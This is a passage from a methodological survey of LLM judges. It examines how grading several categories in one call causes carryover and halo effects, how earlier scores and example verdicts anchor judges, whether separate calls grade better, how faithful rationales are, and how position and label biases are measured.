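The main obstacle is getting enough wrong answers. If the judge votes for wrong answers about 40% of the time, measuring a difference between two authors to within 3 percentage points takes roughly 2,000 wrong answers from each, or fewer if the votes on matched answers tend to agree. Strong models rarely make that many mistakes on questions with an answer key. Roytburg and colleagues had only 20 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-72B on mathematics, where it showed one of the largest preferences in their study. Getting more would require harder questions, on which the judge would also be more likely to guess.

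## How one category's judgment influences the next

A verdict can depend on the judge's other verdicts as well as on who wrote the answer. In the running example, a judge that grades all four categories in a joint call may accept the method partly because it has just accepted the goal. Carryover occurs when the judge's reasoning or verdict on one category influences its verdict on another.

Carryover can inflate a score even when its effect is equally strong in both directions. Suppose the judge would accept 30% of wrong methods if it judged the method alone. In a joint call, it accepts 40% of them after accepting the goal and 20% after rejecting it. If it accepts the goal in 80% of these cases, its false positive rate for the method is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 20% = 36%. The rate rises by 6 points because the judge accepts the goal much more often than it rejects it. A judge that rejected most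 goals would instead be too strict about methods.

### How carryover works

The probability that a language model gives to each token depends on the prompt and on everything it has written so far. Let x be the transcript and description, c₁ to cₙ the wording of the n categories, and rₖ and vₖ the rationale and verdict on category k. If the judge writes each rationale before its verdict, the probability of a verdict in a joint call is

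P(vₖ | x, c₁, …, cₙ, r₁, v₁, …, rₖ₋₁, vₖ₋₁, rₖ)

In a separate call, it is

P(vₖ | x, cₖ, rₖ)

The first formula contains three things that the second does not, and each could change the verdict:

- The wording of the other categories. A judge that also sees a category for tone may stop counting rudeness as part of the method. It reads all the wording before it writes anything, so this can affect even the first verdict.
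- The earlier verdicts. After three verdicts of yes, a fourth yes continues the pattern.
- The earlier reasoning. If the judge misreads the transcript while discussing the goal, it may repeat the mistake when it discusses the method.

The rationale rₖ appears in both formulas, but in a joint call the judge writes it after the earlier rationales, which may influence it too. A judge that gives only verdicts has no earlier reasoning to repeat, unless it reasons before it answers. In that case, it may consider all four categories before it writes the first verdict, so its reasoning about the outcome could affect its verdict on the goal.

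Some of this influence may be useful, since knowing the speaker's goal can help the judge assess the other categories. The formulas show only that the verdicts in a joint call can depend on one another. Experiments are needed to test whether they do and whether the dependence causes errors.

### The first measurement

In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 grade news summaries from SummEval, a dataset that includes expert ratings. In a single reply, GPT-4 scored each summary from 1 to 10 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, in that order. Coherence means the sentences fit together well, and consistency means the facts match the article. A summary can be well organised and still get the facts wrong, so the two scores should sometimes differ.

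GPT-4's scores for coherence and consistency had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the experts' scores. Stureborg and colleagues attribute GPT-4's high correlation to anchoring, in which a first number pulls later estimates towards it. Part of the gap, however, arises because the experts gave most summaries a 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency, and such a narrow range limits how strongly those scores can correlate with others. GPT-4 gave many of the same summaries low marks.

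In a second test, Stureborg and colleagues moved coherence from first place to second, third and fourth, and measured how well GPT-3.5 Turbo's coherence scores agreed with the experts'. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two raters put every pair of summaries in the same order and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. τ was 0.400 with coherence in first place, 0.391 in second, 0.359 in third and 0.368 in fourth. Ignoring ties, a fall from 0.400 to 0.368 means that the judge and the experts ordered about 68.4% of pairs the same way instead of 70%. The researchers give no margin of error for this small drop, but they still recommend scoring one quality per request.

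### Halo in judges and in people

Carryover is one possible cause of the halo effect, in which ratings of different categories correlate more strongly than the qualities being rated. Human raters also show this effect.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested whether LLM judges show a stronger halo effect than trained people, meaning that their score for one skill influences their scores for others more. Twelve LLM judges scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian school examination, on five skills. Good writers tend to be good at several of these skills, so a plain correlation between scores would overstate the halo. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to predict each score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the skill's difficulty, then measured halo as the average correlation between the residuals, the parts of the scores that the model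 didn't predict.

This residual halo averaged 0.26 for the judges and 0.15 for trained people who rated two sets of English-language essays. Sunkavalli had decided in advance that a difference above 0.10 would count as more halo, and the actual difference was only 0.016 above that threshold. But the judges and the people rated different essays, in different languages and on different scales.

Eleven of the judges then scored the English essays on the same traits as the people, and the comparison reversed:

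| Essay set | Judges' residual halo | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 (median 0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 (median 0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The 11 judges made 7,700 calls for 700 essays, exactly one per judge per essay, which indicates that they scored the traits jointly. If they had scored each trait in a separate call, the low figures would not measure carryover in joint calls. But the replies were too short for the judges to explain their scores first, so the result may not apply to judges that write long rationales.

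The measure depends heavily on which other raters are in the statistical model, so the reversal doesn't show that people have more halo than judges. The same human ratings had a residual halo of 0.00 to 0.26 when Sunkavalli modelled them alone, and 0.36 to 0.59 when they were modelled alongside the judges. This is probably because there were eleven judges and only two people, so the model's estimate of an essay's quality mostly reflects the judges' scores. If a person rates an essay higher overall than the judges do, all of that person's scores for it will look too high, which looks like halo even if the person judged each trait independently. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and notes that the second comparison took place only after the result of the first was known.

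Comparing the judges with themselves avoids this difficulty. Six of the cheaper judges rescored 125 of the Brazilian essays with a separate call for each skill. Their median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and it fell for five of the six. This was an exploratory test on a small sample, but the essays and judges were the same, so it is fairly good evidence that the joint call caused about half of the halo. The other half can't have come from other categories in the request, because each request covered only one. It may come from the judge's general impression of the essay, which separate calls don't remove. Less halo doesn't guarantee more accurate verdicts, and in *PRIMEAPE* separate calls were on average slightly less accurate than joint ones.

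### Why correlated scores do not prove carryover

Two categories can get similar scores because the qualities they measure overlap. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports scores for 210 attempts at consulting tasks on five criteria meant to be distinct. The correlations between the criteria ranged from 0.45 to 0.74. According to the paper, the five criteria probably measure only two or three underlying qualities. The highest correlation was between data integrity and correctness of execution, and work with bad data is unlikely to be correct.

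Scores can also agree because the category's definition has little effect on the judge's verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), not the MT-Bench paper with a similar title, describes a test on 1,000 conversations about health. The researchers kept each conversation and answer the same but reversed the meaning of the criterion, which should have reversed the verdict. The judge reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for answers from Gemma and 32.2% for answers from Llama. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty despite a manual check. Still, a judge that gives the same verdict on a criterion and its opposite will probably give similar verdicts on goal and method too, even in separate calls.

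A comparison with people has a further problem, because random error in ratings lowers the correlation between them. If ρ is the true correlation between two qualities, the correlation between their scores is roughly

ρ × √(reliability of the first score × reliability of the second score)

where reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences and not the rater's random error. If two qualities correlate at 0.5 and both scores have a reliability of two thirds, the scores correlate at only 0.33. A judge with less random error would show a higher correlation than people even if it had no halo at all. Random error could therefore explain much of the experts' low figure of 0.315, but it can't explain why GPT-4's scores for two different qualities were almost interchangeable. GPT-4 may have copied its first score, or it may have formed one opinion of the summary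 and given it twice.

### Changing the order of the categories

To separate these explanations, an evaluator has to change what comes before a verdict and keep everything else the same, for example by randomizing the order of the categories. Neither the method's real quality nor the judge's general impression of the description depends on whether the judge scores the method first or fourth. If the method gets higher scores in one position than in another, the arrangement of the request must be responsible.

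Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, ran such a test with six open-weight judges from the gpt-oss, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 families. The judges scored 96 stories on six categories and 400 news summaries on four, always in a joint call and on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers rotated the list of categories forwards and backwards, which gave 12 orders for the stories and 8 for the summaries, with each category in each position exactly twice.

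They then used a Friedman test, which ranks the scores each text received when a category appeared in different positions and checks whether some positions rank higher across all the texts. Position had a significant effect in 58 of the 60 tests (six judges times ten categories), while chance alone would produce about three. The average difference between a category's best and worst position was between 0.21 and 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and the dataset. The largest difference was 0.80 points, for Qwen3.5-9B on the summaries, which could turn a mediocre average into a good one.

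The judges were instructed not to write explanations, and the four Qwen and Gemma judges didn't reason before they answered, so earlier reasoning can't be the cause for those four. The remaining possible causes are the earlier scores, the order in which the judge read the categories, and position itself, since a judge might become harsher towards the end of a list. The rotations can't separate these causes. They also can't show which earlier category had the influence, because a category usually follows the same neighbour in a rotated list.

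*Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (2026), which summarises a competition for automatic graders, also reports that one team's scores changed far more when it reordered the criteria than when it repeated the same run. An evaluator who only repeats runs in one order would therefore miss most of this variation.

That team averages the scores from the original order and its reverse. This cancels an effect that grows evenly from the first position to the last, but not an advantage that belongs only to the first position, because the categories in the middle of the list never come first.

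Xu and colleagues tested whether a fuller rotation brings the scores closer to human ratings. They compared the average over all the rotated orders with the average over the same number of runs in one fixed order. Rotation clearly improved the correlation with human ratings in 6 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset. The largest gain was for gpt-oss-20b on the stories, from 0.201 to 0.290, and the smallest gains were below 0.01. Random orders worked about as well as the exact rotation, and their correlations never differed by more than 0.02. Part of the gain probably comes from averaging over different prompts, since a judge at temperature 0 gives nearly the same answer each time to the same prompt.

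Averaging over orders prevents any category from having a permanent advantage, but it doesn't make the verdicts independent. In every order, the judge still gives its later scores after seeing its earlier ones, so the halo effect can remain.

### Substituting an earlier verdict

A more direct test changes the earlier verdict. The evaluator gives the judge a transcript, a description and a verdict on the goal, asks it to judge the method, then repeats the request with the opposite verdict. If the judge accepts 150 of 200 methods after a yes and 120 after a no, the earlier verdict has changed its acceptance rate by 15 percentage points. The transcripts, descriptions and wording are the same both times, so neither overlapping categories nor a general impression can explain the difference.

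The same approach can test the other two kinds of influence. The evaluator adds a favourable or unfavourable rationale to the supplied verdict to see how much the earlier reasoning contributes. To test the wording, the evaluator asks for a verdict on the method alone, with and without the other three categories listed in the prompt.

An effect in these tests doesn't prove that carryover makes the judge less accurate, because a correct verdict on the goal can help it assess the method. With human labels for the method, the evaluator can compare the judge's true and false positive rates on the method after a correct goal verdict, after a wrong one and after none. Carryover inflates the score if wrongly accepting the goal makes the judge wrongly accept the method more often.

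### Earlier scores from other calls

Separate calls prevent carryover only if the judge can't see earlier results. Many systems pass those results on, for example when a model revises a rejected answer and the next request includes the old score. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect with eight judges and 20 fixed texts, including summaries, code reviews and stories. The judges scored each text from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as acceptance.

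Some requests contained only the text and the instructions. Others also included a statement that the text was a revision, the attempt number, and an earlier score. The researchers had drawn this score at random between 0 and 3.99, so it contained no information about the text. Seven of the eight judges still gave lower ratings when they saw it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings dropped the most, by 0.71 points, and its acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's ratings dropped by 0.41 points and Llama 3.3 70B's by only 0.03, while Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear effect. The drop was much smaller for code reviews than for other kinds of text.

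The judge may have lowered its ratings because it learned that the text had already failed, rather than because of the earlier number itself. All the earlier scores were below the passing mark, and the request also mentioned previous attempts. In a closer test of GPT-4.1 on one story, the drop was about the same whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, but on one summary, higher earlier scores led to higher new ones. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge that they would need a control with an irrelevant number to separate these explanations. They tested no earlier scores of 4 or above, so the experiment doesn't show whether a high score would inflate the next one.

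One experiment came closer to the substitution test. It used 219 messages that people had given one of three labels for compliance with a company's rules. GPT-4.1 classified each message twice, once without an earlier label and once with a wrong one in the prompt. The wrong label reduced its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 messages that it had classified correctly without an earlier label, it gave 17 the wrong label from the prompt.

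Seeing earlier labels also made GPT-4.1 worse at correcting mistakes. On another 222 messages that an older classifier had mislabeled, GPT-4.1 gave the right label 21.6% of the time when it didn't see the old label and 11.3% when it did. A developer who asks a second judge to review the first judge's verdicts should therefore hide those verdicts until the second judge has given its own.

In all these tests, the earlier result concerned the same question the judge was answering. The tests show that a verdict in the prompt can sway a judge, but a verdict on the goal may influence the judge's verdict on the method less than an earlier verdict on the method would.

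Telling the judge to ignore earlier results had mixed effects. In the test with wrong labels, GPT-4.1 with this warning was right 74.4% of the time whether or not the prompt included a wrong label. But on the summary, the earlier score lowered the rating by 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the drop to 0.63 points. Leaving the earlier score out of the prompt is simpler and doesn't depend on the judge following an instruction.

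### Verdicts in the examples

Many judge prompts include a few graded examples, which are also earlier verdicts and can affect a judge even if every category has its own call. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, measured this with Llama 3.1 8B, which compared a model's answers about videos with reference answers and accepted or rejected each one. The researchers changed how many of the prompt's four graded examples had a verdict of yes and kept the answers to be judged the same, using 200 from each of two datasets, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA.

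| Examples with a verdict of yes | Accepted, NExT-QA | Accepted, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 of 4 (two sets of examples) | 55.5% and 55.0% | 61.5% and 66.0% |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human verdict | 56.5% | 63.5% |

With three positive examples, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 percentage points higher than people's on NExT-QA and 19.5 points higher on MSVD-QA. Three negative examples did not cause a comparable drop. People had rejected 87 of the 200 NExT-QA answers. With three positive examples, the judge accepted 66 of these, a false positive rate of 76%, compared with 38% and 46% for the two balanced sets. With the balanced sets, the judge accepted nearly the right number of answers only because it also rejected about a third of the good ones.

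Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge is already biased towards yes, so positive examples reinforce that bias while negative ones have to overcome it. Their figures give this little support, since the judge with balanced examples accepted about as many answers as people did. They present the explanation as an interpretation because they didn't record how close the judge was to changing its verdicts.

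The main weakness of the experiment is that only one set of examples had three positive verdicts, and that set also had a different mix of question types. Something about those four examples other than their verdicts could have made the judge lenient. Among prompts with a single example, scores were also 5 to 7 points higher on average when the example's verdict was yes. But in those runs, the model that wrote the answers saw the example too, so the example could have changed the answers themselves.

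The result supports Autorubric's precaution of balancing the verdicts in its examples. Developers who pick only good answers as examples may raise their scores without noticing. An evaluator can check for this by replacing some accepted examples with rejected ones and grading the same outputs again.

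## Whether separate calls grade better than a joint call

Separate calls prevent carryover between verdicts, but they also remove context that might help. A judge given only the category for method isn't told that tone has its own category, so it may reject a good account of the method because of a mistake about tone. Separate calls are more accurate only if carryover causes more errors than the missing context does. Two studies from 2026 ran both designs on the same human-labelled items.

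### Four conditions in PRIMEAPE

*PRIMEAPE* contains 2,205 comparisons between two answers to the same instruction. More than half are in English, and the rest are in French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. For each comparison, a person chose the better answer or called a tie in five categories (relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality) and wrote a reason for each choice.

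Twelve judges then faced the same choices under four conditions. The researchers used either one joint call or five separate calls, and asked either for verdicts alone or for rationales of one or two sentences first. In the joint calls with rationales, the judge wrote all five rationales before its first verdict, so every verdict could draw on all of them.

The main measure was macro-F1. For a single label, such as "tie", precision P is the share of the judge's ties that people also called ties, and recall R is the share of people's ties that the judge found. The F1 score combines them:

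F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for "A", "B" and "tie", so a rare label counts as much as a common one. People called 94.6% of the safety comparisons a tie, so a program that always answered "tie" would nearly always be right about safety, but its macro-F1 there would be 39.4 out of 100.

The average macro-F1 of the twelve judges was roughly as follows. (The first figure is an average of the published scores, and the other three follow from the published differences.)

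| | Verdict only | Rationale, then verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Joint call | 38.3 | 39.7 |
| Separate calls | 38.1 | 36.6 |

Without rationales, separate calls scored 0.2 points lower than joint calls. With rationales, they scored 3.0 points lower, and all twelve judges did worse with separate calls. Rationales lowered separate calls' score by 1.5 points and raised joint calls' score by 1.4.

The gain for joint calls came from the three weakest judges, which often failed to give a readable verdict, and the researchers counted each failure as an error. When asked for rationales, these judges gave readable verdicts more often, and their macro-F1 rose by 7.0 points on average. The other nine judges lost about half a point on average, so rationales did little to improve the judgment of models that could already follow the format.

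The loss for separate calls is harder to dismiss. Among the seven judges that gave valid verdicts at least 90% of the time in every condition, rationales lowered the score of separate calls by 2.0 points. With rationales, separate calls scored 2.3 points below joint calls.

*PRIMEAPE* doesn't establish why this happens, but the pattern across categories suggests an explanation. In separate calls, rationales lowered performance by 4.6 points on truthfulness, 1.7 on safety and 1.3 on relevance, and made almost no difference on naturalness and overall quality. Truthfulness and safety are also the categories with the most ties. A judge that has to write about truthfulness alone may look for a difference between two equally truthful answers and then choose a winner. In a joint call, it can mention the difference under another category. The judges also wrote about twice as much per category in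 separate calls (65 tokens instead of 33), although the instruction was the same, so the extra writing could be part of the cause.

Several features of the study limit what it can show about the two designs:

- Only one person labelled each comparison. A reviewer checked the work, but the researchers couldn't measure how often two people would have agreed.
- Each judge answered each request once, so a difference of 0.2 points could easily be chance.
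- The judges date mostly from 2024 and 2025. The newest include GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.
- The researchers chose the prompt for each language by its results in joint calls without rationales, which may have favoured joint calls slightly.

The human labels may also favour joint calls. Annotators filled in all five categories on one form, with instructions to judge each category independently. If one choice still influenced the next, the labels contain a halo effect, and a judge with a similar halo effect would agree with the labels more often.

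### A test on single items

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch tested newer judges on a task closer to the running example. The judges graded one item at a time, either deciding whether it met a category or choosing a level on a scale. The 1,021 items came from nine sets, which the paper calls panels, and included chemistry answers, essays by language learners and chatbot replies. They yielded 5,003 item-category pairs, all with human labels.

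Three inexpensive judges graded every pair twice, once in separate calls and once in a joint call for each item. They explained every verdict in both runs. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the joint calls were, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Judge | All nine sets | Without the learner essays |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +1.5 (0.4 to 2.6) | −0.5 (−1.9 to 0.8) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +1.4 (0.5 to 2.3) | −0.7 (−1.6 to 0.3) |
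| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +0.3 (−0.7 to 1.4) | +1.2 (−0.1 to 2.5) |

The clear advantage of joint calls for Luna and Gemini comes entirely from the essays, which make up almost a third of the pairs. Joint calls raised accuracy on the essays from 14.1% to 20.0% for Luna and from 29.8% to 35.9% for Gemini. All three judges graded the essays much more harshly than people did. Luna's scores were on average 1.28 levels too low in separate calls and 1.05 levels too low in joint calls. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more generous grading rather than a better understanding of the essays.

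The effect also differed by trait. Luna's accuracy on phraseology rose from 7.8% to 19.4%, while its accuracy on cohesion fell from 44.6% to 32.6%. This could happen if a joint call pulled the scores for different traits closer together, as a halo effect would, but Rao and Callison-Burch didn't test that explanation.

The results most relevant to the running example come from the two sets with only yes/no categories, the chemistry answers and a set of health conversations. Across three judges and these two sets, the difference ranged from 0.9 points in favour of separate calls to 2.2 in favour of joint calls. None of the six differences was statistically significant.

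Although their averages were similar, the two designs gave different verdicts on 24.3% of pairs for Luna, 22.6% for DeepSeek and 11.6% for Gemini. Some of this is random variation, because repeating identical joint calls on a tenth of the items changed 13.8%, 12.1% and 7.4% of verdicts, respectively. On those same items, changing the design altered more verdicts than repeating the joint call did, by 9.5 percentage points for Luna, 10.3 for DeepSeek and 3.5 for Gemini. The joint runs took place eight days after the separate ones, so an unannounced model update could also have contributed.

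Neither study found that separate calls improve average accuracy. *PRIMEAPE* found that they clearly reduced it when the judge also had to write rationales. Rao and Callison-Burch's judges also explained their verdicts, but showed no consistent loss outside the essays. These judges were newer and graded single items instead of pairs, and either difference might explain the disagreement.

Similar accuracy doesn't mean that the two designs inflate a score equally, since their errors may go in different directions.

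### What separate calls cost

Rao and Callison-Burch's separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests as the joint calls, but cost much less than 4.9 times as much:

| Judge | Joint calls | Separate calls | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.01 | $1.84 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $11.52 | $20.59 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $3.40 | $4.18 | 1.2 |

DeepSeek's ratio depends partly on which companies happened to be running the model on each date. At DeepSeek's list prices, the ratio would have been about 1.6.

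Most of the cost came from the text the judges generated, including reasoning that the user doesn't see. A judge has to reason about every category in either design. Discounts for repeated prompt text also lowered the cost of separate calls. Without them, Luna's separate calls would have cost about 2.4 times as much as its joint calls.

The ratio could be higher for long transcripts, because each separate call includes the whole transcript again. In Rao and Callison-Burch's requests, the category came before the item, so providers could reuse little more than the general instructions. An evaluator with long transcripts could put the transcript and description first and the category last, so that providers could reuse most of the text across the four calls. The evaluator should settle on this order before measuring the judge's error rates, because changing a prompt's layout can change the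 verdicts.

### Whether rationales explain verdicts

A convincing rationale is poor evidence that a judge's verdict is right, even though evaluators often ask for rationales to check the judge's work.

*PRIMEAPE* tested this on 390 of the judges' rationales in English, Norwegian and Urdu. The researchers read each rationale without seeing the instruction or the answers and tried to work out which verdict it supported. They identified the judge's verdict from 85% of the rationales when it matched the human label and from 87% when it was wrong. Only 2% of the rationales for wrong verdicts pointed to the correct verdict instead. The researchers found reasoning that contradicted its own conclusion in 1.8% of rationales. A reader who checks only whether the reasoning supports the verdict would therefore miss nearly all of these errors.

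The content of the rationales was more informative about whether a verdict was correct. Rationales for wrong verdicts covered less of the reasoning that people had written than rationales for correct verdicts did, scoring 21 to 23 out of 100 in an automated comparison, against 36 to 39. An evaluator can use this difference only if people have written reasons to compare against, and those people will usually have given verdicts too, which the evaluator could compare with the judge's directly.

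A rationale may also leave out what caused the verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), a paper on judges that evaluate summaries, describes earlier evidence of this in language models generally. Turpin and colleagues showed that models often use a hidden cue to reach an answer but don't mention it in their written reasoning. Later work found that reasoning models also seldom disclosed hints that had clearly influenced their answers.

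An evaluator can look for such omissions with the substitution test described earlier, which changes the goal verdict in the prompt and asks the judge about the method. If the judge accepts the method after a yes on the goal and rejects it after a no, the goal verdict affected the result. If both rationales discuss only the method, they omit that influence. The evaluator can also cut the rationale short and ask for the verdict immediately. If the verdict rarely changes, the rest of the reasoning probably had little effect on it.

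An evaluator can also ask for the score first. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tried this in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, which studies ways to make a model write about a chosen topic or avoid toxic language. Their judge, OLMo 2 32B, scored short texts from 0 to 2, with a separate call for each category. The prompt they adapted asked for an explanation before the score, but they found that the judge agreed better with people when the score came first. This also cut the output from about 150 tokens per judgment to 10.

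Macocco and colleagues don't report agreement for the original order, so the size of the improvement is unknown. With the score first, the judge's kappa with human raters, counting near misses as partial agreement, was 0.78 for whether the text contained the topic, 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for following the instruction.

The low figure for following the instruction shows that a judge may not apply a clear definition even in a separate call. The prompt told the judge to give a 1 to texts that only elaborated on the instruction, such as a definition of "belief" in reply to "Explain a belief". People gave these texts a 1, but the judge often gave them a 2. The judge scored 176 of about 1,200 texts one point higher than people did, and most of those the researchers inspected only elaborated on the instruction.

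Reasoning models reason before their visible reply, even when that reply omits a rationale. *PRIMEAPE*'s conditions without rationales included two such models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so those conditions tested the effect of a visible explanation, not of reasoning itself. In Rao and Callison-Burch's separate calls, hidden reasoning made up about 90% of the text that Gemini generated. Joint calls reduced hidden reasoning by about a third for Gemini and DeepSeek and by half for Luna, with little loss of accuracy on most sets.

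### Designs between the two

An evaluator can keep some of the context without letting every verdict affect every other. For 200 transcripts and the four categories of goal, method, tone and outcome, the main options are:

| Design | Calls | Sees other verdicts? | Sees other categories' wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, fixed order | 200 | Yes | Yes |
| Joint, one random order per transcript | 200 | Yes | Yes |
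| Joint, averaged over four rotated orders | 800 | Yes | Yes |
| Two groups of two categories | 400 | Within the group | Within the group |
| Separate | 800 | No | No |
| Separate, with all four definitions | 800 | No | Yes |

Randomizing the category order requires no extra calls, although the halo effect can remain. Averaging over four rotated orders takes as many calls as grading each category separately, so it makes sense only if the evaluator expects the joint context to help.

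Separate calls without rationales have the best support among the designs that prevent carryover between verdicts. In *PRIMEAPE*, they scored almost the same as joint calls, and they require less output than calls with rationales. An evaluator who wants rationales to read can ask for them after the verdict, or only for a sample of items.

Grouping related categories involves a tradeoff. The judge may need the goal to assess the outcome, so it seems sensible to grade those two in one call and leave tone out. But a judge that wrongly accepts the goal may then wrongly accept the outcome as well. Carryover can often do the most damage between categories that share the most context. Neither *PRIMEAPE* nor Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison tested partial groups, so there is no good evidence that they work better than fully separate calls or a single joint call.

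An evaluator could also provide context by defining all four categories in each separate call and adding the instruction, "Judge only the method. Other calls cover the goal, tone and outcome." This would tell the judge where a mistake about tone belongs without showing it a verdict on tone. The compromise is plausible, but an evaluator should test it before relying on it, since the extra definitions could distract the judge.

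### Choosing a design with a pilot

Since the published differences are small and vary by dataset, an evaluator with some human labels should test the designs on the task itself. In the running example, a pilot could work like this:

1. Pick 100 of the 200 transcripts at random and have people label all four categories, which gives 400 verdicts. They should label every goal first, then every method, and so on, so that one label is less likely to influence the next.
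2. Grade the 100 transcripts with joint and separate calls, each with and without rationales. This takes 100 + 100 + 400 + 400 = 1,000 calls.
3. Run each design again, for 2,000 calls in total, to see how many verdicts change by chance.
4. Calculate the true and false positive rates for each design and category, not just overall accuracy.
5. Choose a design, then have people label the other 100 transcripts and measure its error rates there. The winner of a four-way comparison has usually had some luck, so its pilot results will tend to look too good.

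Suppose joint and separate calls disagree on 80 of the 400 verdicts, or 20%, which is within the range that Rao and Callison-Burch found. If the separate call is right on 50 of these and the joint call on 30, separate calls are 5 percentage points more accurate, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.03. The true p-value may be somewhat higher, because verdicts on the same transcript aren't independent. Resampling whole transcripts accounts for this.

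The 95% margin of error in this pilot is about 4.4 points, so the pilot can detect only fairly large differences. Detecting a difference of 1.5 points, like the one Rao and Callison-Burch found for Luna, would require about 3,400 labelled verdicts, or 850 transcripts. False positive rates are even less certain because they are calculated only from negatives. If a third of the descriptions are wrong, the pilot contains about 133 negatives across the four categories, and the margin of error on a difference in false positive rates is about 8 points.

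If the pilot finds no clear winner, the choice depends on how the developer will use the scores. A developer who wants to know which category a model fails needs verdicts that don't influence one another, so separate calls without rationales are safer. A developer who grades thousands of transcripts every day and mainly wants to notice large changes can save money with joint calls in random order. In either case, the labels from the second 100 transcripts show how often the chosen design wrongly accepts a description.

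## Whether position and length still sway judges

Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that LLM judges favoured answers for their position in the prompt and for their length. Results from 2026 studies conflict on whether judges still do. Position bias is easier to test than length bias because moving an answer doesn't change its quality, while lengthening it might.

### The swap test

The evaluator shows the judge the same two answers in both orders. If a different answer wins after the swap, the judge has picked the same position both times.

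Suppose models A and B each describe the speaker's goal in all 200 transcripts. For each transcript, the judge has to pick the better description, once in each order:

| Result over both orders | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Model A's description wins both times | 85 |
| Model B's description wins both times | 65 |
| The first slot wins both times | 40 |
| The second slot wins both times | 10 |

The verdict reversed for 50 of the 200 transcripts, or 25%. The judge favoured the first slot in 40 of these and the second in 10, so it leans towards the first slot by (40 − 10)/200, or 15 percentage points. If the judge had no lean, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.00002 by McNemar's exact test. A judge that reversed 50 verdicts but split them 25 to 25 would be just as inconsistent but have no lean.

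A judge's preference for one position can change which model looks better. If A's description always comes first, A wins 85 + 40 = 125 of 200 comparisons, or 62.5%. If it always comes second, A wins 85 + 10 = 95, or 47.5%. Averaging the two orders gives 55%.

A judge that favours neither slot overall may still give verdicts that depend on the order. For example, it might favour the first slot when both answers are long and the second when both are short. To check, the evaluator sends each pair again in the same order, as well as in the swapped order. If repetition changes 10% of the verdicts and swapping changes 25%, order accounts for at least 15 percentage points. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* calls this difference the excess. It can understate the effect of the swap, because a random change sometimes cancels one that the swap caused.

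The evaluator also has to decide how to count reversed verdicts. Soumik (2026) recorded them as ties. On 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, this raised all five judges' agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 points. People had called 24% of those comparisons ties, while four of the judges had called only 3–4% ties, so the extra ties were often right. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons in which one answer is clearly better, the same rule lowered agreement by 1.5 to 11.1 points, because a tie there is always wrong. An evaluator who only needs a win rate can give each model half a win for every reversal. In the example, this gives A 85 + 25 = 110 wins, again 55%.

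### Option labels

In most pairwise prompts, the first answer is also labeled "A", so the swap test can't separate a preference for the first slot from a preference for the letter. The evaluator can separate them by exchanging the letters and leaving the answers in place. A 2024 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, reported that Llama 2 answered "(B)" whatever the labels stood for.

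A judge may also pick a label by default. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* tested eight decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Three of them always returned A when both options had the same probability. The researchers excluded these ties because counting them would make a tie look like a preference for the first answer.

In the first version of *JudgeSense*, the correct answer always came first. Eight of nine judges answered "A" every time on two of the four tasks, whatever the wording of the question, and so got a perfect consistency score. The paper described this as a sign of strong position bias, but an excellent judge would have given the same answers, so the data couldn't distinguish position bias from good judgment.

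The benchmark now shows both orders, but this alone doesn't fix the consistency score, because a judge that always answers "A" is still perfectly consistent across wordings. The revised version therefore reports accuracy separately.

Yes/no labels can cause a similar mistake. The first version of *JudgeSense* asked about factual accuracy in five ways, and in one of them "no" meant that the answer was accurate. Judges seemed to contradict themselves on about 37% of the reworded questions, mostly because "yes" had changed its meaning. Correcting for this raised their consistency to about 90%. An evaluator who suspects a judge of favouring "yes" can ask both whether a description fits and whether it fails to fit, but has to reverse the answers to the second question before comparing them.

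### Position bias in recent judges

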